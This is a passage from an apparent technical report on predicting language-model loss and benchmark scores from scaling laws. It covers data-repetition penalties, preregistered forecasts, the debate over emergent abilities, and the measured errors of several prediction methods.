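Most of this ambiguity is about the floor, E, which no experiment comes near. At 3 × 10²¹ operations, the largest budget in the chart that Sun and Xiao decoded, the refitted law gives a loss of 2.22 nats, 0.40 above its floor. Researchers have to infer the floor from how quickly the curve flattens, but a change in the exponents can produce much the same flattening. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes more generally that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that estimating the floor adds error that is tied to the other constants.

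In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats. This uncertainty hardly affects predictions within the range of the data, because the other fitted constants shift to compensate. At 10²⁶ operations, where the floor is nearly all of the predicted loss, one standard error is about half of the loss that further scaling could still remove.

All of this assumes that the formula has the right shape. It may not, because the exponent can change as compute grows. A broken power law follows one power law up to some point and another after it, so on log-log axes it looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei drew ten points from a curve whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, added 2% noise, and fitted an ordinary power law with a floor. Two of the fits had fitting losses within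 0.12% of each other, but at 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Every fit within 1% of the best put the loss at that distance between 0.12 and 0.24. The curve that generated the points gives about 0.045. That curve has no floor, but its bend looks like the start of one, so every good fit overestimated the loss by a factor of at least 2.6. The size of this error does not carry over to language models, whose losses fall much more slowly, but the reason for it does. A band drawn around all the good fits covers only uncertainty about the constants, so the true loss can lie outside it if the formula is wrong.

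### Limited, repeated and changing data

The Chinchilla law counts every training token as new. The hypothetical model trained with 10²⁶ operations needed 18.3 trillion tokens, and a developer without that much good text has to repeat some of it. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch.

Muennighoff and colleagues made an early attempt to allow for this in 2023, with a formula in which repeated tokens lose value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this formula the first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, while later repeats are worth less and eventually add nothing. Repetition never raises the loss in the formula, but real models overfit with enough repetition, and their loss on new text rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this for a model of 300 million parameters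 trained on 200 million tokens, and notes that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting their law.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs. Both the Chinchilla law and the 2023 formula predicted losses that were too low under heavy repetition, and the gap grew with model size. Their simplest correction adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

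P × R × N/U.

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and P a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for a big model trained on little text.

They also tested whether the correction leads to better decisions. With 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla law predicts the lowest loss with 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. A more flexible version of their own law predicts it with 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. When they trained both models, the first reached a perplexity of 20.44 and the second 17.73, a difference of 0.14 nats in loss. The penalty also depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training, cut P by about 70%.

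More recent measurements suggest that moderate repetition costs little. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs on the same amount of fresh text, for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

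epochs, where D counts all training tokens, repeats included. This comes to between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and more than ten at 300. Beyond that the losses could be severe, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

Loss can therefore start to rise if compute grows while the amount of training text stays fixed. With 500 million unique tokens, the fit by Chai and Xiong puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, beyond which more compute makes the model worse however it is used, within the range they studied. None of these experiments used models much larger than 2 billion parameters, and a different training recipe could move the turning point, as the result on weight decay suggests.

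The order and quality of the text also matter, even when all the counts, including N and D, are the same. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data.

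Forecasters can account for some of these changes by measuring them and including them in the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) does so for data quality and repetition. Its formula predicted the losses of models up to 7 billion parameters, larger than any used in the fit, including some trained on data mixtures the fit had not covered. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

### Losses predicted in advance

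The best public test for language models comes from the same Delphi runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguous. Marin, the open project behind Delphi, fixed rules for choosing the learning rate and other settings at each compute budget, and fitted a scaling law to the small runs. It then registered a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with 10²³ operations. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

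The difficulty of that forecast depends on how much the loss had to fall. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the loss falls from 2.40 to 2.03 nats over the same distance, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 18%. An error of 0.2% at 10²³ operations is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%, far less than the factor of 14 or more between the extreme fits. Marin committed to its forecast beforehand, so it could not have picked the most flattering curve afterwards. But one success does not show that the standard procedure will usually pick a good fit from the set.

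Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second attempt at the same scale. This model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training began. The run finished with a lower loss, which is good for the model but still an error in the forecast.

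Scaling laws have also predicted losses for models trained on data other than text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and compute up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Five models were then trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. Their losses were within 0.66% of the predictions, with an average error of 0.26%.

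These projects had well-controlled pilot runs, which many others lack. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable.

### The range the evidence supports

Premise 1 is well supported up to about 100 to 300 times the largest compute in the fit, if the training recipe stays fixed and most of the text is new. Within those limits, careful forecasts have had errors below 1%. Public tests stop at about 10²³ operations, but OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's loss is evidence that the method can work for larger runs.

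A fitted loss curve can be trusted only within a limited multiple of the pilot runs' compute. For a forecast about a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to stay within a factor of 300, the pilot runs would have to reach about 3 × 10²³ operations, three times the compute of the largest Delphi model. A leading laboratory can afford runs of that size. An outsider who extends the published Chinchilla curve, which was fitted mostly to runs below 10²² operations, is extrapolating by a factor of more than 10,000, and no public test shows that the curve holds that far.

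Even a 1% error is less reassuring at that scale, because it is about a quarter of the drop in loss that the refitted law predicts between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations.

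## How loss turns into a benchmark score

The second premise is that models with the same loss get the same benchmark score. The relationship between loss and score depends on how the benchmark is graded. Under some grading rules, the score can stay at chance for a long time as the loss falls, then rise quickly.

### Two ways to predict a score

In two-stage prediction, the forecaster first predicts a loss from the size of the training run and then converts the loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use what they call a task loss. This is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer of a benchmark question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They assume that it follows the same formula as the Chinchilla law, with new constants for each benchmark. A second formula converts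 the task loss, L, into accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The score from guessing is b, the highest possible score is a + b, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. The steepness is k, which is negative here because accuracy rises as loss falls. The curve is S-shaped because weak models have high loss and score no better than guessing, while strong models have low loss and scores that level off near 100%.

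In an invented example, a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 1.0 and k = −10. Cutting the loss from 1.4 to 1.2 raises the score from 26% to 34%. Cutting it to 1.0 raises the score to 62.5%, and cutting it to 0.8 raises the score to 91%. Errors in the loss forecast also matter more in the middle of the curve. An error of 0.02 moves the predicted score by almost 4 points near a loss of 1.0, but by only about 0.3 points near 1.4.

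Direct prediction leaves out the loss. Krajewski and colleagues keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20 and fit

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy and C the training compute. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random).

The formula has no counterpart to the irreducible loss, because a perfect model could in principle score 100%. A variant allows for a lower ceiling, since some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions. Krajewski and colleagues rejected an ordinary power law for accuracy because its gains can only slow down as compute grows, while on some benchmarks the gains first speed up. Their formula allows gains to speed up and then slow down. If a model scores 40% on a four-option test and α is 0.2, the formula gives 26% with a hundredth of the compute, 31% with a tenth, 52% with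 ten times as much, 65% with a hundred times and 75% with a thousand times.

Two-stage prediction lets a forecaster see whether an error came from the loss or from the conversion. It can also handle models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, which compute alone does not distinguish from others. However, errors in the loss carry over into the score, as Krajewski and colleagues point out. It is also unclear which loss to use when a test asks for a working program, since many different programs would pass. Direct prediction avoids that choice but needs small models that already do better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Each group found its own method more accurate on its own models.

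### Why exact matching produces jumps

Some benchmarks accept an answer only if every token matches the reference. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this case to show how smooth progress can look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ.

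| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 removes a third of the errors but adds only about one point to the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70 points. Under a power law with no floor, each halving of the loss takes the same multiple of compute. The loss roughly halves between 0.80 and 0.90 and again between 0.90 and 0.95, so these two steps take about the same multiple of compute, but the first adds about 11 points and the second about 24.

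The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect the direct formula to work. Since p is e^(−loss), the accuracy is e^(−n × loss), and therefore

−log(accuracy) = n × loss.

If the loss on the answers falls as a power of compute with no floor, −log(accuracy) falls as the same power. Krajewski and colleagues fit this formula, with a constant A that grows with the length of the answer. Real tests are more complicated because some tokens are harder than others and errors are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the lack of independence but find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

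A small test adds to the appearance of a jump. A model that answers 0.08% of questions correctly on average will almost always score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to test the GPT-3 family, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Long reasoning problems have the same structure, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump improves gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Zhao puts the general case in a formula:

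A_s = P(Z_s > τ).

Z_s is a continuous measure of how well a model of scale s does on a problem, τ is the level needed to pass, and A_s is the share of problems passed. When most values of Z_s lie just below τ, a small improvement across problems raises many of them to τ at once, so A_s rises sharply.

### Why multiple-choice answers flip

A multiple-choice test requires only one decision per question, so errors do not compound as they do in long answers. Scores are still hard to forecast because they depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each, it answers incorrectly, even though the loss on the correct option is 0.92 nats in both cases.

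The example comes from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They follow the calculation from a model's raw output to its score:

1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, as one possible continuation among all the text it could produce.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
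3. The evaluator keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The evaluator marks the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share.

Rescaling can even cancel out an improvement in the loss, as in this invented case:

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.004 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.40 | Right |
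| Larger model | 0.008 | 0.010, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.40 | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, which lowers the loss on that option by 0.69 nats. The correct option's share of the total probability across the answer options stays the same, but a wrong option now has a larger share, so the model's answer goes from right to wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested five families of open models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's training compute and its result at each step of the calculation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation of compute with the log-probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Taking the exponential of the log-probability did not change the ranking of models.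 Rescaling to the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and right-or-wrong marking cut it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Part of the last drop is inevitable. Even when models answer a question wrongly up to some scale and correctly at every larger scale, the correlation between compute and the right-or-wrong result is at most about 0.87. It falls below 0.75 if the switch happens among the smallest or largest quarter of the models. This does not explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, because the shares at that step are still continuous.

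A continuous measure also fails to solve the problem if it depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. In the example with a probability of 0.4 on the correct option, the Brier score is 0.48 when the remaining probability is evenly spread and 0.615 when most of it is on one wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation.

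Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations need not cancel out over a thousand questions, because a shift between wrong options affects the score only when one of them is close enough to overtake the correct option. Still, correlations for single questions can understate how well the score on a whole benchmark can be forecast. The researchers themselves cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks.

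### Emergence and the dispute over it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against compute, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some scale, then rises sharply to well above it. They also conclude that nobody could predict this rise by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

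One example is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and models from Google's LaMDA family until about 10²³. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested changing it. Google's PaLM kept the same general design, was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and scored above chance. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected PaLM to do no better than guessing.

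Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trace many such jumps to the choice of metric. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the same outputs improved smoothly with scale. They also examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these abilities were scored by exact matching or by marking multiple-choice answers right or wrong. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that compress and rebuild images, by measuring the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. That share rose suddenly as the networks grew, even though the networks improved smoothly.

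They supported the BIG-Bench result with an automatic measure, the emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. By this measure, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed any emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objects that the cutoff, a score of 100, was very strict. A lower cutoff would count more cases as emergent but would not affect the finding from Wei's list.

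In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that exact matching is often what users care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Wei also cites a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself, measured on the correct answers, has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

Another reply uses pretraining loss in place of model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared loss with performance on 12 benchmarks for more than 30 models, all trained on the same English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size or amount of training, which is good evidence for premise 2 within a single training recipe. On eight of the benchmarks,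 scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. With a threshold η and guessing counted as zero, performance is

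f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as the loss falls. On MMLU and C-Eval, they checked whether continuous metrics would remove the threshold. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about the same level. The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not mean that the models had learned anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 on a four-option test, and one that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. By this standard, they argue, some of the smooth Brier curves in the 2023 paper still show emergence, because only the largest model beats guessing.

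A test's format may explain part of the MMLU threshold. Bhagia and colleagues note that models over a wide range of sizes make measurable progress when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers. When models must instead see all the options and pick a letter, they cannot use the format until they have several billion parameters. A model may therefore know an answer before it can pick the right letter. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because their models improved smoothly on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format. They attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

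Later experiments also found abrupt changes that remain under a softer metric. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on a specially designed set of tests swung abruptly during training, even when measured by the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers. Performance on ten common datasets was stable, however, so the result gives little reason to expect such swings on standard benchmarks.

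The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that scored near chance. They also accept that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, only claiming that some reported cases came from how researchers analyzed the results. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private. Du and colleagues concede that their threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to their own text and tokenizer, and that there may be no further thresholds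 at lower losses.

### Smooth in hindsight and predictable beforehand

Wei accepts that benchmark scores might rise smoothly if developers trained models of every intermediate size, but points out that forecasters still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve.

The S-shaped curve from the earlier example shows why. Suppose a second benchmark has the same curve, except that the halfway point L₀ is 0.8 instead of 1.0. Small models with a loss of 1.4 score 26.3% on the first benchmark and 25.2% on the second. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, so a forecaster could not tell the two curves apart from these scores, even though both curves are smooth. Larger models with a loss of 1.0 score 62.5% on the first benchmark and 34% on the second.

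A sudden rise in a benchmark score can also be predictable. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.70 solves almost no 20-token problems, but its loss of 0.357 nats per token is easy to measure. If a reliable scaling curve predicts a loss of 0.010 nats per token for a larger model, a forecaster can calculate its expected score, about 82%, before anyone trains it.

To predict a jump, a forecaster needs a quantity that already changes in small models and a reliable way to convert it into a score. For exact matching, multiplying probabilities gives a rough conversion. For multiple choice, the forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) are somewhat hopeful that this can be done, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the correct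 option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers do not know whether anyone can extrapolate them accurately.

A threshold in the loss raises a similar problem. With the amount of data fixed, Du and colleagues combine their definition with a power law for model size, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. The ability should then appear at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

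A forecaster who knew η could work out the necessary model size in advance. However, every model with a loss above η scores at the level of guessing, so the forecaster cannot find η from those scores. Complex tasks may also lack an obvious quantity to measure. Barak notes that nobody may know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

At the time of the reply, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute could predict scores on exact-match or multiple-choice tests. Bhagia and colleagues have since provided some for several multiple-choice benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another case, a set of experiments called DataDecide, in which measures that use the probability of the correct answer gave useful predictions for MMLU and several other benchmarks with only 0.01% of the target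 compute. But these predictions were only about which training data would produce the better model, not what that model would score.

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than the scale at which they appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different models first reached 50% on a range of tasks. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best performance, so even the order depends partly on how one defines when an ability appears.

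Signals from inside a model may give earlier warning than the loss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied small transformers whose new ability depends on a known internal mechanism. In 80 training runs, the ability took about 1.19 times as long to appear as its internal precursor, which let the researchers predict its arrival about 15% of training in advance. The loss curves helped rank the runs but gave no advance warning. The method requires knowing both the ability to look for and its internal precursor, and the paper does not establish that it works for leading models.

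## Predicting scores when only scale changes: tests within one training recipe

Premise 2, that a given loss corresponds to a given score, should hold best when one developer trains a series of models that differ only in scale, because the training text, architecture and benchmark procedure stay the same. In recent tests of such series, the better methods predicted larger models' scores with average errors of about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Much of that evidence comes from short extrapolations and from benchmarks on which the smaller models had already made progress.

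### The early forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss and its results on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model solves by writing code that passes tests. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI made the HumanEval forecast by fitting a power law to smaller models and extrapolating over a factor of about 1,000 in compute.

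The curve tracked the mean log pass rate. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. Taking the logarithm before averaging makes a rise from 0.1% to 1% count as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the measure shows progress on hard problems long before a model solves them reliably. But zero has no logarithm, so the method cannot use a problem that a small model never solves. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that the method still failed to predict the full set of problems. Performance on individual problems could also get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

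In 2024 Meta used two-stage prediction to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge, with the negative log-probability of the correct option as the intermediate loss. The same year, Gadre and colleagues averaged error over many tasks and found that the logarithm of this average was nearly linear in the loss on held-out text. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their two formulas to a "ladder" of small models and used only tests in which the model ranks a list of possible answers.

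The four groups each narrowed their predictions to part of a benchmark, a single test, an average or one type of question. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves open how scores on a typical individual benchmark change with scale.

### How many benchmarks scale regularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and examined each one separately. They counted a task as regular if its score stayed close to

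y = a × e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score, x the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed along an S-shaped curve.

The choice of held-out text could also reverse a comparison. Some models were trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. When loss was measured on source code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the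 C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without making it better at everyday language. The problem arises when the training text changes, so it matters less to a developer who holds the recipe fixed.

Differences in how researchers run a benchmark are harder to dismiss as a reason that scaling trends vary. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide experiments, which shared some training datasets. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in the second. The two sets differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend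 appeared among Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider range.

The study classifies the shapes of curves and does not measure prediction errors, so its 39% figure is not a success rate for forecasts. An S-shaped task counts as irregular here, but a forecaster can still predict it with an S-shaped formula once the rise has begun. A task with no trend can also be easy to forecast, if every model scores close to chance and the forecaster predicts more of the same. The figure does show that a forecaster who picks a familiar benchmark and assumes a simple curve will often have the wrong curve.

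### The size of the errors

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted accuracy directly to compute with the formula given earlier, −log Q = A/C^α. They trained 130 models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The largest had about 17 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens. For their main test, they fitted the curve to runs using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in that range.

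The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. In the earlier invented example, a model that scores 40% would reach 50% with 6.7 times the compute, so a guess of "no change" could easily miss by 10 points at the far end of this compute range. When scores are low, measuring error in points can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. On LBPP, a programming test, the average error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

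The researchers also tried predicting in two stages on the same runs. The average error was 4.4 points when they used a straight line to get from loss to accuracy and 4.7 when they used a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two stages. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid version fitted the smaller models better than a broken power law did but predicted the larger ones worse.

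Tests that require a written answer give a forecaster another option, which is to let the model try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem it is

1 − (1 − q)^k,

where q is the chance of success on one attempt. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so repeated attempts can reveal progress that a single attempt would miss.

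Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts of this measure on Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. Their formula adds a constant to the direct law:

−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

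with a separate fit for each k. In a backtest on GSM8K, they hid the largest model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² operations, and predicted it from checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during its training) that had used less compute. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed one within a factor of about 30.

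Even the good forecasts had errors of around 10%, measured on the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 47% or 54%. If the true rate is 2%, the forecast is 1.4% or 3.0%, which is off by at most about one percentage point but by up to half of the true rate.

Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, observed that questions in the same benchmark improve at different rates. Averaging their losses causes problems for any method that converts a mean loss into a score. For example, a model with losses of 0.1 and 3.0 on the answers to two questions gives the correct answers probabilities of 90% and 5%, so its expected score is 48%. If both losses were 1.55, the mean loss would be the same but the expected score would be 21%. A single curve from mean loss to accuracy can therefore work only if the spread of difficulty across questions changes in a regular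 way with scale.

Their remedy is to group the questions before fitting anything:

1. Each small model answers every question 100 times, which gives a pass rate for every question at every model size.
2. A clustering program groups questions whose pass rates rise in a similar way.
3. The forecaster fits a curve to each group and discards groups that barely improve or whose curves look unreliable.
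4. The remaining curves predict the larger model's score on the questions that were kept.
5. A second curve, calibrated on models that already exist, converts that score into one for the whole benchmark.

They predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks using eight smaller models, the smallest with 122 million parameters. The average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. The four rival methods had average errors between 3.1 and 5.3 points. The method that predicts the loss first had the highest average error, which agrees with the result at Apple, but two of the three direct methods did almost as badly, at 5.0 and 5.2. Leaving out the loss is therefore not enough to make a forecast accurate.

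Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Its inputs were a model's benchmark scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens of held-out text. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for sigmoid curves that map loss to accuracy. Its prediction ranges, meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 77.6%.

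This forecast covered the later part of a run whose beginning was known, so it provides little evidence about predicting a larger model from smaller ones. The test also included new training data and unfamiliar architectures, which made it harder than a test within one recipe. The table lists the recent results alongside the GPT-4 forecast. Any compute gaps are measured from the largest compute used in the fit unless stated otherwise.

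| Study | Known results | Predicted results | Compute gap | Benchmarks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report | Smaller OpenAI models | GPT-4 | About 1,000 times | Part of HumanEval | Did not cover the full set |
| Lourie and colleagues | Two earlier sets of experiments | None | None | 46 tasks | 39% scaled regularly |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs up to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Models up to 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times | 12 | 2.0 points |
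| Schaeffer and colleagues | Smaller or earlier Pythia checkpoints | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Useful up to about 100 times | 128 GSM8K problems | About 10% of the log pass rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight smaller models | One model, 70 billion parameters | About 330,000 times from the smallest model | 8 | 1.55 points |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of a run | Rest of the same run | Up to 5 times | 66 tasks | 1.99 points |

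The gap in compute is 330,000-fold because Xu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, which made compute grow with the square of the number of parameters. This figure overstates the difficulty of the forecast, because the other seven models covered part of that range.

### Whether equal losses give equal scores

An accurate forecast from compute does not by itself confirm premise 2, because the direct methods do not use pretraining loss. Some of the same studies tested the link between loss and score more directly.

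Xu and colleagues found that training loss did not always predict benchmark scores, even among models from a single developer. On C-Eval, the Chinese examination benchmark, smaller models could score higher than larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate beat models with the same loss trained with the usual gradually declining rate. The researchers suggest that a smaller model needs more training to reach a given loss and may then generalise better.

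This conflicts with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the relationship between loss and capability stayed the same across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed fixed. The disagreement may be one of degree, since loss and score can be closely related overall even if scores differ slightly at equal loss. Such a difference still matters for a forecast meant to be accurate to two points.

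Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid curves the true loss at each later point in the run, so none of the 3.56-point error could come from a bad loss forecast. The sigmoid's errors on Pythia and on a model that is only partly a transformer were about four times its errors on new runs that differed from the training runs only in their random starting point. So the conversion from loss to score works much better within a recipe than across recipes. This is consistent with premise 2 in the ideal case, but it is a disadvantage for an outside forecaster.

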